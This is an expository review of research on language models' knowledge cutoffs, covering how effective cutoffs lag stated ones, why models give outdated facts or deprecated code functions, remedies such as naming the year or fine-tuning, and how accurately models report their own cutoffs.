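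However, replay hurt performance on the documentation for PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016. Models that gave equal space to every past month had a perplexity about 13 percent higher there than models that used only new text. Li and colleagues explain that replay gave too much weight to pages from before the library existed. Replay did help with NumPy, an older library, and with questions about mathematics, where old pages are still useful. So the best mixture of old and new text depends on how fast a subject changes, but a general-purpose model has to use one mixture for all subjects. No method they tried beat retraining on every test.

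The researchers' tests of change over time all measure perplexity, because at this scale they could not get a clear enough signal from right and wrong answers. This limits what the tests can show about outdated facts. The researchers did separate Wikipedia passages that had changed from those that had not, and calculated perplexity on the proper nouns alone. They compared an updated model with the model trained on the whole period, using passages from months after the updated model's training. The updated model's perplexity on names was about 7 percent higher in changed passages and about 6 percent higher in unchanged ones. That small difference barely indicates that some of the names had become wrong.

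### What an average hides

Lazaridou and colleagues also tested factual knowledge, with 438 questions about who held 22 government posts in 2019. They trained models on news up to the end of each year from 2012 to 2019, and models whose training data ended earlier were substantially less accurate. But an older model could still use new facts when they were supplied. On a reading test that included an article containing the answer with each question, a model trained on text up to the end of 2008 did exactly as well on 2009 news as one trained on text up to the end of 2009.

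More recently, *RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on about 6,000 claims, which they could judge true, false or "Unknown". GPT-4o had an F1 score of 70.1 on claims from before 2024 and 48.7 on claims from 2025 onwards. The correlation between its verdicts and the truth, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, fell from 0.41 to −0.02. It answered "Unknown" more often on the later claims, but still to only 29 percent of them, although its verdicts on the rest were about as good as guesses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's F1 score fell less, from 72.9 to 64.4, and it answered "Unknown" to 9 percent of the later claims.

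The size of the drop is less certain than these numbers suggest. Yang and colleagues say they compare claims from before and after each model's cutoff, but they use the same two date ranges for all seven models. The earlier claims probably also include more general knowledge, such as the most common human eye colour, while the later ones are more often rumours and news, which are harder to judge at any date. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so we can't assume that GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 would do as badly on claims from after their cutoffs.

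The answers to most questions people ask did not change last year, which can make an outdated model look better than it is. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly on the day its training data ends, and two years later the answers to 50 of them have changed. If it had been right about 45 of those 50 and still gives the old answers, its overall accuracy falls from 90 percent to 85.5 percent. A developer might well accept that drop, but accuracy on the 50 questions whose answers changed has fallen from 90 percent to zero.

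Perplexity can hide even more, because it averages over all words. The rise from 21.11 to 22.45 in the first news collection means that the average surprise per word increased by about 0.06. If all of that increase fell on one word in a hundred, the older model would be giving those words about 1/470 of the probability the comparison model gave them. The actual loss was more spread out, and common nouns accounted for much of it. But for 287 words that had recently become frequent, such as "Ardern" (New Zealand's prime minister from late 2017) and "Novichok", the older model's perplexity was 110, about five times its overall figure.

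High perplexity on a new name shows that the model gave it low probability, but not how much probability it gave the old one. If an office changed hands after the corpus closed, the model gives the old name the same probability as it would if the officeholder had stayed. The model that Dhingra and colleagues trained on text labeled with years did become less confident about kinds of facts that change often. That could lower a model's confidence about mayors in general, but it can't identify which mayors have left office.

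## Why does a model's knowledge of a source often end before its stated cutoff?

A corpus that closes in 2023 can contain much more text about a subject written in 2019 than in 2023. A model trained on it may be most familiar with the subject as it stood in 2019, years before its stated cutoff. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks a model for tax advice. The developer advertises a 2023 cutoff, but the model's knowledge of the tax code ends in 2022, and the user doesn't realise it.

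Cheng and colleagues measured effective cutoffs for one source at a time, defining each as the date of the version of the source that the model matches most closely. Finding that date requires a source whose documents exist in many dated versions, so they chose Wikipedia.

### Monthly versions of 5,000 pages

They downloaded the 5,000 most edited Wikipedia pages as they stood in each month from April 2016 to April 2023, for a total of 85 versions per page. They then measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version. For each month, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5 percent of the results and averaged the rest, which removes oddities such as a page that an editor had temporarily replaced with a redirect.

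Raw perplexities of unrelated models aren't comparable, so the researchers put every model on the same scale. If P(m) is a model's average perplexity for month *m*, its relative perplexity is

R(m) = (P(m) − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

where P_min and P_max are the model's lowest and highest monthly averages. The month with a relative perplexity of 0 is the effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

Suppose a page about a football club names the manager, and the manager changed in 2020. A model that learned mostly from 2019 copies of the page would assign the old manager's name a higher probability than the new one, so its perplexity would be lower on the 2019 version. One page is weak evidence, but across thousands of pages such differences produce a curve with a dip. The dip stayed in the same place when the researchers used only 100 pages, and became unreliable at 50. Larger and smaller models in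 the same family had their dip in the same month.

| Model | Web crawls in the corpus | Separate copy of Wikipedia | Version with the lowest perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, GPT-Neo, GPT-J | 2013–2020 | March 2020 | March 2020 |
| LLaMA | 2017–2020 | August 2022 | A few months before RedPajama's |
| RedPajama | 2019–January 2023 | March 2023 | Mid-2019 |
| FalconRW | 2008–February 2023 | None | Around January 2020 |

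The models in the first row learned from the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text, and their effective cutoff matches the date of its Wikipedia copy exactly. RedPajama's training data included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best matched the mid-2019 versions of the pages, so its effective cutoff is almost four years too early.

Newer models show the same lag. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, repeated the test on five models from the OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families, all with training data up to December 2023. Each model's perplexity was lowest on page versions from between September 2018 and November 2020, 37 to 63 months before the cutoff. If they reused the original page versions, which stop in April 2023, that limit would account for up to eight months of each gap.

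Cheng and colleagues found no such lag for newspaper articles. They collected 500 *New York Times* articles for each month from January 2016 to July 2020 and tested the models whose web data ended by 2020. Perplexity began to rise in early 2020, as expected. Newspaper articles usually stay unchanged after publication, whereas a much-edited Wikipedia page exists in dozens of versions. This suggests that models lag on Wikipedia because they also train on older versions of the same page.

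### Old text in new crawls

Cheng and colleagues searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of training data to see where the older versions came from. They used the opening of each Wikipedia page as a query and took the ten best matches. They compared each match with all 85 monthly versions, counting the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. If the closest version differed by less than 20 percent of the match's length, they treated the match as a copy of that version.

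Over 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's corpus were versions from before 2023. Most came from web crawls, and most of those dated from around mid-2019, the period for which the model's perplexity is lowest. So if an office changed hands in January 2023, more than four out of five copies of a typical page about it would name the previous holder.

A crawl made in 2023 can contain Wikipedia pages as they stood in 2016, because other websites copy Wikipedia articles and presumably many never update their copies. FalconRW's developers removed everything hosted on wikipedia.org, but the corpus still contained Wikipedia articles that other sites had copied. Adding recent crawls to a corpus therefore adds less recent information than their dates suggest.

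### Copies that deduplication misses

Developers try to remove repeated text from a corpus, a step called deduplication. If it worked perfectly, ten copies of the 2019 version of a page would count only once in training. But Cheng and colleagues found many copies that had survived it:

- FalconRW's corpus has two copies of the article on the Qing dynasty in which the quoted passage differs only in its reference numbers, such as [147] in one and [148] in the other.
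- The developers of C4, a cleaned web crawl from April 2019 that RedPajama and LLaMA both include, meant to keep only one copy of any repeated run of three sentences. Two copies of the article on Natalie Portman remained, with the same sentences and different line breaks.
- RedPajama's web data contains the same text about Adam Sandler ten times, with no differences at all.

These failures tend to favour old versions because other websites have had years to copy the 2019 version of a page but little time to copy the 2023 version. The newer version may appear only once, in the developer's own copy of Wikipedia.

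Even a program that removed every exact duplicate would keep both the 2019 and 2023 versions of a page, since they aren't identical. A stricter program might treat them as near-copies and keep just one, but it would need some way to choose the newer.

The Pythia models provide a controlled test of whether the number of copies matters. Their developers trained one set of models on the original Pile and another on a deduplicated version. The original includes the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, so that models would see it more often, and deduplication removed the extra copies. The models trained on the deduplicated text lack the sharp dip in perplexity that the others show at March 2020, and their lowest perplexity comes at an earlier date.

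This is good evidence that repeating a version makes a model more familiar with it, and it shows that deduplication can make a model's knowledge older if the repeated text was the newest. It is weaker evidence about RedPajama, where the problem is too many old copies, because nobody removed those copies and retrained the model. In a later paper, Van Adrichem and colleagues give March 2020 for three deduplicated Pythia models and attribute the date to Cheng and colleagues, but the plot in that earlier work shows an earlier date for the deduplicated version. Van Adrichem and colleagues may have copied the date for the standard models.

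The Pile result suggests a fairly easy remedy for developers, which is to deliberately repeat the newest version of an important source. This worked for the Pile partly because web crawls made up a small share of it. A corpus with far more web text would probably need many more repetitions.

### Text that nobody has written yet

Even a perfectly cleaned corpus would contain relatively little about its last months, because people go on writing about events for years. A simple model gives a sense of the possible size of this effect. Suppose that the share of a period's eventual coverage that exists when the period is *a* years old is

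C(a) = 1 − exp(−a/2)

The 2 in this formula is an assumption chosen for illustration, not a measurement. With it, coverage builds up as follows.

| Age of the period when the corpus closes | Share of eventual coverage |
| --- | --- |
| 3 months | 12% |
| 1 year | 39% |
| 2 years | 63% |
| 5 years | 92% |

Suppose also that a language model needs a quarter of the eventual coverage to answer questions about a period reliably. Setting C(a) to 0.25 gives *a* = 2 ln(4/3), or about seven months. The model's effective cutoff would then be that long before the end of its corpus, even if the corpus contained no outdated copies. If coverage grew more slowly, with 5 in place of 2, the gap would be about 17 months.

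Little data directly tests this. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often phrases such as "In 2015" occur in the pretraining text of OLMo 2, which runs to December 2023. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second. This is consistent with recent years being underrepresented, but the peak is too early for the formula to explain. By the formula, coverage is 92 percent complete after five years, so 2018 should be mentioned nearly as often as 2008 if equal amounts are eventually written about both. Old pages that are still online probably also contribute to the peak.

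Some evidence suggests instead that a model's knowledge can extend to its stated cutoff. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) had models forecast events whose outcomes they might already know from training. It scored them by the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so higher scores are worse. GPT-5.1's score rose abruptly by about 0.13 at its stated cutoff, September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose by about 0.17 at its own, January 2025. Human forecasters found the questions on either side of the cutoffs about equally hard. If coverage of events built up slowly, we would expect the models' scores to worsen gradually over the months before the cutoff.

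These results are compatible if events people publicly forecast, such as elections, get heavy coverage within days. The slow build-up would then matter mainly for less prominent facts, like the appointment of a museum director, which a few local papers report and other writers mention only years later.

### Questions about dated events

A more direct way to find where a model's knowledge ends is to ask it about events in order of date. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) wrote such a test in *LLMLagBench*. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and used a language model to draft about 8,400 questions from them. They kept the 1,713 questions that nobody could have answered reliably before the news broke, about seven per week. One asks for the date of the actor Adan Canto's death. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) applies a similar method to dated financial facts.

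The language model that drafted the questions also graded each answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one, and its grades agreed closely with those of two human annotators. The researchers then looked for dates at which a model's average score dropped. Their algorithm divides the sequence of scores into stretches, each with its own average, and adds a new boundary only if the improvement in fit outweighs a fixed penalty. The penalty keeps the algorithm from treating every chance run of low scores as a boundary.

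They tested 35 models. The table shows how often seven of them declined to answer questions after the last boundary.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured boundaries | Refusals after the last boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
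| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | March 2024, June 2024 | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 | 96% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | January 2024 | 13% |

GPT-4o's knowledge ended at its stated cutoff, but GPT-OSS-120B, also from OpenAI, lost most of its accuracy ten months before its own. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 until February 2023, then 0.93 until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Its stated cutoff is accurate in that it had almost no knowledge of later events, but its knowledge had become patchier nearly two years earlier.

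Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such double boundaries may reflect separate phases of training, for example a main corpus that ended in early 2023 and a smaller update later. That is plausible for any single model. But twelve of the 35 models, from nine companies, have their first boundary in February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have all closed a main corpus in the same month. The questions may have become harder at that point, or a source of text that many companies use may have shrunk. Harder questions can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o and Grok-4 show no drop there. The algorithm also describes any decline as a series of steps, so the two boundaries could represent a gradual decline like the one in the coverage formula.

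Refusals also complicate the measurement. The prompt told the models to answer "I don't know" rather than speculate, and after the last boundary the refusal rate ranged from 13 percent for Gemma 3 4B to 99 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A developer can train a model to decline questions about events after a certain date, and that model would score zero on them even if its corpus contained the answers. The researchers therefore describe their dates as the earliest probable cutoffs. Gemma 3 4B answered most questions about the period after the boundary, but its average score was 0.14 out of 2, so nearly all its answers were wrong.

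### Knowledge from after the stated cutoff

A model can also know about events after its stated cutoff. This matters most to researchers who test whether models can predict the future, because a model that already knows an outcome isn't predicting it. Paleka and colleagues think a model's knowledge may extend up to a few months past the stated date. Their GPT-4o experiment suggests this but doesn't settle it. They recommend leaving a buffer of a few months after the cutoff, or using only events from after the model's release.

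The event questions provide two more possible cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores dropped at its stated cutoff of September 2021 and again in April 2022, so it apparently had some information about the months in between. Grok-3's only boundary is a month after its stated cutoff, a difference too small to mean much.

Models sometimes appear to know text from after their cutoff because a publication date, like a crawl date, can be later than the date the text first appeared. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o's training data included technical books from the publisher O'Reilly, using five books published after the model's cutoff as a comparison group. Parts of two of those books had been online before the cutoff. *Building Green Software* came out in March 2024, but draft chapters were available from July 2023, and the model identified passages from it as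 often as passages from books that the researchers suspected were in the training data.

Both errors can occur in one model, and they don't cancel out. For example, its developer may have trained it on user conversations from after the stated cutoff, while most of its Wikipedia text was four years old.

### What a perplexity minimum measures

The Wikipedia results show which version of a text RedPajama assigns the highest probability. This can differ from what the model would output when asked a question, so the results don't establish that RedPajama believes it is 2019, or even that it will answer questions as if it were.

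Most of the words in a Wikipedia page stay the same from year to year, and many of the changes are to phrasing, layout or reference numbers. An outdated name may account for two or three tokens out of 512. The rescaling also hides the size of the effect, because a model whose perplexity varies by half a percent over seven years and one whose perplexity varies by 20 percent both get a curve that runs from 0 to 1.

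Other text in the corpus also affects what a model knows. RedPajama's training data may contain the opening of a page about a football club mostly in its 2019 wording, but also hundreds of news reports about the manager who arrived in 2020. The model could use those reports to answer a question about who manages the club.

Llama 3.1 8B allows a rough check because it has been given both kinds of test. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that its perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia pages from May 2019. On the event questions, Pęzik and colleagues found a single drop, in March 2023. Its scores were already low before the drop, at 0.56 out of 2. The questions start in 2021, so they could not have shown a decline before then. Pęzik and colleagues also tested the post-trained version, while the perplexity figure is for the pretrained one. But if the model's knowledge had ended in May 2019, its scores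 would not have dropped in March 2023. Estimates based on verb tense also give dates much closer to the stated cutoffs than perplexity does.

*Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a perplexity test that avoids competing versions. Its developers built a classical Chinese language model with a deliberate historical cutoff, measured its perplexity on chronicles compiled after that date, and grouped the results by the year of the events described. The chronicles are too late to be in the corpus, so low perplexity for a given year can't come from training on the same page. This comes closer to measuring how much the corpus contains about each year, though it still doesn't show what the model would answer.

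Asking models for facts hasn't settled the question either. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked models for the most recent instance of recurring events, such as the Winter Olympics. An answer of "PyeongChang" would imply a date between 2018 and 2021. The answers didn't clearly indicate any one year. A better test of RedPajama would ask the model who holds several hundred offices that changed hands between mid-2019 and early 2023, and check whether it names the old holder or the new one. Cheng and colleagues didn't run this test, so their results don't show how often a model that has seen both names gives the outdated one.

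## Do models repeat old claims when newer ones were also in the corpus?

An outdated answer is evidence of how much weight a model gives old text only if the newer answer was also in its training corpus. A useful test therefore has to use facts that changed before data collection ended.

Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2024), in *DyKnow*, compared the answers of 24 models with current Wikidata entries and labelled them correct, outdated or incorrect. This keeps the answer key up to date, but an answer counts as outdated whether or not the newer fact was in the model's training data. Some of the labels are also wrong. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) compared DyKnow's labels for 1,000 answers from eight models with human judgements. On a scale from 0 to 1, the labels had an F1 score of 0.77 for correct answers and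 0.73 for outdated ones. When the models also had to give the date from which their answer was true, the scores rose to 0.96 and 0.91.

### The year that the answers fit

In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) scored each answer against the correct answer for every year from 2000 to 2023, so they could see in which year a wrong answer would have been right. They used dated Wikipedia tables to build 20,148 questions, such as "Which team won the UEFA Europa League?", and kept only those with at least five different correct answers over the period. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and the researchers judged 185 of 200 sampled questions to be sound.

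Their main model was the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, with training data up to September 2022. Its answers fitted 2019 best. Its F1 score (out of 100) was 17.2 against the answers for 2022 and 19.8 against those for 2021, which ended before the cutoff. When the researchers instead counted the best match in any year, the score was 55.9. This scoring is lenient, because the test questions had about 17 different correct answers on average, which gave each guess many chances to match. Even so, many of the model's wrong answers had once been correct.

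Models can repeat old claims even when a prompt explicitly asks for the latest answer. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked for the "most recent" instance of 18 recurring facts. Base models, which have had only pretraining, gave the answer that was current at the end of the training data to 4 percent of the prompts and a real but older answer to 81 percent. Versions trained further to answer questions refused 54 percent of the prompts, and their answers to the rest were closer to the cutoff.

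### Missing or outweighed?

A model doesn't learn everything in its corpus, so even these errors could come from missing knowledge. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tried to separate errors caused by missing knowledge from errors that occur even though the model has learned the newer fact. They collected 8,746 handovers between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, covering heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. They tested four base models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, from the Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Llama 3.1 families.

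For each handover, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the old and new names, first after a question like "Who is the president of Italy?" and then after a version beginning "As of", with a date from the new holder's term. They counted a conflict if the old name was more probable after the first question and the new name was more probable after the second. If the new name didn't pass a minimum probability after the dated question, they set the handover aside as a fact the model lacked.

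The old name was ahead after the undated question in 53 to 54 percent of all handovers, which is close to chance and includes many people a small model has learned nothing about. Among the handovers that passed the minimum, conflicts made up 4.1 percent for the smallest model and 10.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama had 596 conflicts out of roughly 4,700 handovers where the old name was ahead, or about one in eight. In the others, either the date didn't put the new name ahead or the new name stayed improbable. The model may have learned the newer fact in some of these cases too, since adding a date won't always bring it out.

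Conflicts were more common for heads of state than for any other post, reaching 23.5 percent in one model. But Hossain and colleagues chose the facts because they had changed, and warn that their rates don't estimate how often users encounter the problem. They also compared only two names at a time. When the models wrote freely, they often continued with a definition or named nobody.

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested six models with chat-style training and found errors of the same kind, which they call anachronisms. Asked who owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, Llama 2 7B answered Toshiba. The correct answer was Sharp, and the model's cutoff was in 2022. Asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, the same model answered Thomas Tuchel. Luis Enrique, the correct answer, took the job after the cutoff, so Elbadry and colleagues count this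 as a fact that changed after training. But Tuchel had left in December 2020, and the club had appointed two other coaches before the cutoff. The corpus could have contained both appointments, so the cutoff alone doesn't explain why the model answered Tuchel.

Both studies date from 2026 but tested small open models released in 2023 and 2024. They show that the problem exists but provide little evidence of how often it occurs in a model like GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1.

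### Medical conclusions that later reviews changed

Medicine seems to be a good source of superseded claims because researchers formally update their conclusions. The Cochrane Collaboration publishes systematic reviews, which combine the available studies on a question, and revises many of them as new studies appear. For example, a 2011 review concluded that only larger trials could show whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children. The 2019 version concluded that the antibiotics may reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly.

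In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) found 512 questions on which the conclusion had changed. They asked eight models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, to label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The models gave the outdated label in 32 to 41 percent of cases, and the researchers concluded that all eight rely on outdated knowledge.

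These results are only weak evidence for that conclusion. With three labels, random guessing would match the outdated one about a third of the time. A model's tendency to favor one label also affects how often it matches. Of the 512 outdated labels, 237 were "not enough information" and 152 were "supported", so a program that always gave the first would match 46 percent of the time, and one that always gave the second would match 30 percent. All eight models fall between those two figures. Six of them fitted the old labels better than the new ones, by at most 4.8 points of F1, while Llama 3.3 fitted the new labels better by 7.4.

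The results for all 16,501 reviews that Vladika and colleagues collected are more suggestive. The average score was lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year, and cutoffs around 2023 can't explain a fall that begins so early. The titles of older reviews also appeared more often than those of newer ones in OLMo 2's public training corpus. But the questions from newer reviews may be harder, and the researchers didn't test whether the models followed the reviews that were repeated most.

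In contrast, *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that, on questions about changing clinical guidelines, models' accuracy on historical recommendations was only 25 to 54 percent of their accuracy on up-to-date ones. This test measures something different from the previous one, because recalling what a guideline used to recommend requires knowing when each recommendation applied, and a model can fail at this without preferring old advice. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models generally repeat older medical claims over newer ones.

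### Deprecated functions in code

Programmers build software from libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions. When maintainers replace a function, they usually mark the old one as deprecated, meaning it still works for now but new code should avoid it. In June 2021, for example, the PyTorch library deprecated torch.lstsq in favour of torch.linalg.lstsq.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries. They found 28,125 pieces of public code that used a function from one of these pairs, cut each off just before the function call, and had seven models write the next line. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama 7B, are all now old. Only 9 to 23 percent of the completions used either function in the pair, and 25 to 37 percent of those used the deprecated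 one.

That overall rate mostly reflects the sample, since 32 percent of the original code used deprecated functions and a model that always reproduced the original would have scored about the same. It is more informative to split the sample by the age of the surrounding code:

| Code before the missing line | Share of deprecated functions |
| --- | --- |
| From a function that used the deprecated version | 70–90% |
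| From a function that used the replacement | 9–18% |

Most of the replacements must have been in the training data, because the models usually chose them when the surrounding code was up to date. Yet they still used the old function in up to 18 percent of these cases. Wang and colleagues don't separate replacements introduced before each model's cutoff from later ones, so some of these errors could have occurred because the replacement wasn't in the training data.

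The number of old and new examples doesn't fully explain why models use deprecated functions more often with some libraries than with others. About 14 percent of the sampled SciPy code used deprecated functions, but models chose them 30 to 50 percent of the time. For scikit-learn, about 45 percent of the sampled code was outdated, but models chose deprecated functions less than 20 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that models confuse two functions most when the surrounding code looks the same for both, as when PyTorch moved functions to a new location without changing how they work. The sampled code was public code, which is only a stand-in for the models' actual corpora.

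### What happens when the question names a year

Frequency is the most obvious explanation for outdated answers, given the sixteen-to-one ratio in the museum example and the old pages in web crawls. But naming a year in the question doesn't change the corpus or the weights, so if the model then gives the newer fact, that fact must already have been available, and the wording of the question must have affected the answer.

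Zhao and colleagues ran this experiment on Llama 2 70B. The first row of the table gives its scores after five example questions whose answers don't change, such as "What is the capital of France?" For the second row, they added "As of year 2022" to the same examples and to the question. For the third, they left the year out and used examples with answers from 2022.

| Wording | Against 2021 answers | Against 2022 answers | Best match in any year |
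| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No clue to the year | 19.8 | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Year named | 24.4 | 24.4 | 52.8 |
| Examples from 2022, no year named | 22.8 | 27.6 | 53.6 |

Naming 2021 instead raised the score against the 2021 answers by 5.5 points and against the 2022 answers by only 2.0, so the year did more than make the model more accurate overall. The examples worked even without a year. Like surrounding code, they gave the model evidence of which period to answer for. In both cases the score for the best match in any year fell slightly, so the model also gave more answers that had never been true.

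In the conflicts Hossain and colleagues had identified, putting a date before the question put the new name ahead of the old one in 61 to 81 percent of cases. Asking for the current, most up-to-date fact did so in only 15 to 42 percent. The date's higher success rate is partly due to selection, because they had chosen these cases for responding to a date. But the instruction often failed even though the model could produce the newer name in these cases.

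A likely reason is that "current" and the present tense fit text from any year. A web page from 2015, for example, also calls the president at that time the current one. Naming the year, as in "in 2024", avoids this ambiguity.

Hossain and colleagues also changed the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. When they copied activations from the end of the dated question into the model's processing of the undated one, at a single layer, the answer changed in 72 to 85 percent of conflicts. But the most effective layers were near the end of the network, where the activations may already contain the new name. In a separate test, they shifted the activations in the direction that a date typically moves them, and the new name came out ahead in 29 to 62 percent of conflicts. A random shift of the same size had this effect in 18 to 31 percent, so in many cases the old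 name can't have been far ahead.

None of this rules out an effect of frequency, which probably determines the answer when the question gives no clue to the period. Consistent with this, conflicts in the three larger models were most common for handovers in 2020 and 2021. By the time the corpus closed, someone who took office in 2012 had been written about for a decade, while someone who took office in 2024 may not have appeared at all. Successors from 2020 and 2021 fall in between, with enough text about them for a model to learn their names but not enough to outweigh the text about their predecessors. But this is only a correlation. A direct test would be to train the same model on corpora that differ only in how often each name appears.

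### When a text says what it replaces

Another explanation is that old texts don't indicate that they have been superseded. PyTorch's documentation states that torch.lstsq is deprecated, but the code that uses it looks the same as before. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that developers eventually update only 22 percent of outdated function calls.

The text of a court decision also stays the same after it is overruled. The US Supreme Court overruled *House v. Mayo* (1945) in *Hohn v. United States* (1998), but a reader can learn this only from later documents. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) tests whether models can identify the overruled case when they are given the text of the later decision. A model that passes might still rely on *House v. Mayo* when it answers from memory. Congress publishes a table of overruled Supreme Court decisions, which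 *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) cites. A researcher could test memory by asking models about the legal rule in each pair of decisions in the table, with and without a date.

Wang and colleagues took cases where a model had used a deprecated function in up-to-date code, and added a comment naming the old function and its replacement. The smallest model then used the replacement in 26 percent of cases, and GPT-3.5 did so in 97 percent. Since the models only needed to copy the name from the comment, the result doesn't show that they lacked a record of which function came later. Using the replacement properly was harder, and GPT-3.5's new line matched the original programmer's in only 20.5 percent of cases, though some of the other lines may have been valid alternatives.

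Their second method deletes the deprecated name, writes in the replacement, and lets the model finish the line. It requires control over how the model generates text, so they could use it only on the six open models. It fixed 85 to 99.6 percent of cases, and 31 to 48 percent of the lines matched the original. The remaining errors included wrong arguments and, in one case, a function that doesn't exist, which resulted when the model added to the inserted name.

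Both methods also depend on someone maintaining a list of replacements. Compiling the first version of this list took about three working days for eight libraries in one programming language.

### Training a model to give its latest answer

A developer can also train a model to answer for a recent year by default. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 5,000 questions that mentioned no year, paired with their 2022 answers. They chose questions the model could already sometimes answer correctly when given a date, to change which facts it used without teaching it new ones. On new questions from other Wikipedia pages, its score against the 2022 answers rose from 17.2 to 27.9.

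Practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain, because fine-tuning on the same kind of questions with answers from random years did not make the model's answers more recent. Ordinary post-training didn't help either. Tülu 2, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions, scored 16.2 against the 2022 answers, slightly below the base model.

The model lacked some facts from 2022 altogether, so the researchers also tried an adaptive method. For each training question, they found the latest year whose answer the model could produce and trained it to state that year before answering. This version scored 25.7 against the 2022 answers, slightly below the first. When each answer was scored against whichever year it matched best, this version scored highest of all, at 57.9, so it gave fewer answers that had never been true.

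Tuning the model to 2022 left most of the problem unsolved. The tuned model scored 27.9 against that year's answers and 55.4 against the best match in any year, so it still gave many answers from the wrong period. The original model scored nearly as well, 27.6, when users supplied five well-chosen examples, which the tuned model didn't need. Tuning to 2019 worked better than tuning to 2022, probably because the corpus contained more text about 2019.

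Correcting facts one at a time has been less successful. Mousavi and colleagues tested knowledge-editing methods, which change a model's weights to replace particular facts, and found that the methods could not reduce outdated or inconsistent answers.

An application could instead add a date or run a search only when a model is about to give a superseded answer, but it would have to recognise those cases. Hossain and colleagues trained a detector on the models' activations. Given one question with a conflict and one without, it ranked them correctly 47 to 66 percent of the time, where guessing would achieve 50. Elbadry and colleagues' detector for facts that changed after a model's cutoff did better, reaching 83 to 95 percent on the same measure. But it gave lower scores to anachronisms like the Toshiba answer, so it would tend to miss cases where the newer fact was already in the corpus.

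## Can a model say where its own knowledge ends?

A language model usually gives a month and a year when asked where its training data ends. This date is its self-reported cutoff, and for some models users have little other information about the cutoff. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot.

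### Where the date comes from

The pretraining corpus closes before the model exists, so a model can't learn its own cutoff from pretraining text about itself. The developer can instead supply the date through post-training dialogues in which the assistant gives its cutoff, or through the system prompt, from which the model only has to copy it. Either would explain why all four Llama models that Pęzik and colleagues questioned repeated the date Meta had published.

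A model may also repeat a date that belongs to an earlier model. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people posted many transcripts in which it gave September 2021 as its knowledge cutoff. GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, gave the same date as its own cutoff, but its accuracy on event questions dropped at events from two years later. OpenChat 3.5, from another developer, also gave September 2021, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave it as one of two answers.

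A model might instead infer its cutoff from the point where its knowledge becomes thin. This estimate would tend to be too early, because the last months of a corpus always look thin. Under the illustrative coverage formula used earlier, a model that placed its cutoff where a period has half of its eventual coverage would be about 17 months early.

Models' self-reported cutoffs tend to be earlier than the ones their developers state. Pęzik and colleagues tested 35 models, 23 of which have a cutoff stated by the developer. The self-reported cutoff matched the developer's month for six of these and was one month to almost three years earlier for the other 17.

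Both borrowed dates and thin coverage could produce this pattern, but several of the answers don't look like inferences. Both sizes of Gemma 3 named an exact day, 9 November 2023. Mistral Medium 3 and 3.1 lost accuracy on the event questions at the same two points, yet gave cutoffs eleven months apart. Three DeepSeek models whose accuracy last dropped in July 2024 gave September 2023, October 2023 and July 2024. If these models had inferred their cutoffs from what they knew, those with similar knowledge should have given similar dates. Determining which explanation applies to any one model would require its post-training data, which most developers don't publish.

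### What models know and what they claim to know

A model that gives the wrong cutoff might still recognise, question by question, whether it knows the answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test in which 20 models were given a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. The models could tell them apart to some extent, but much less well than people could. Questions about past events pose a different problem because they all have answers, which the model may or may not have learned.

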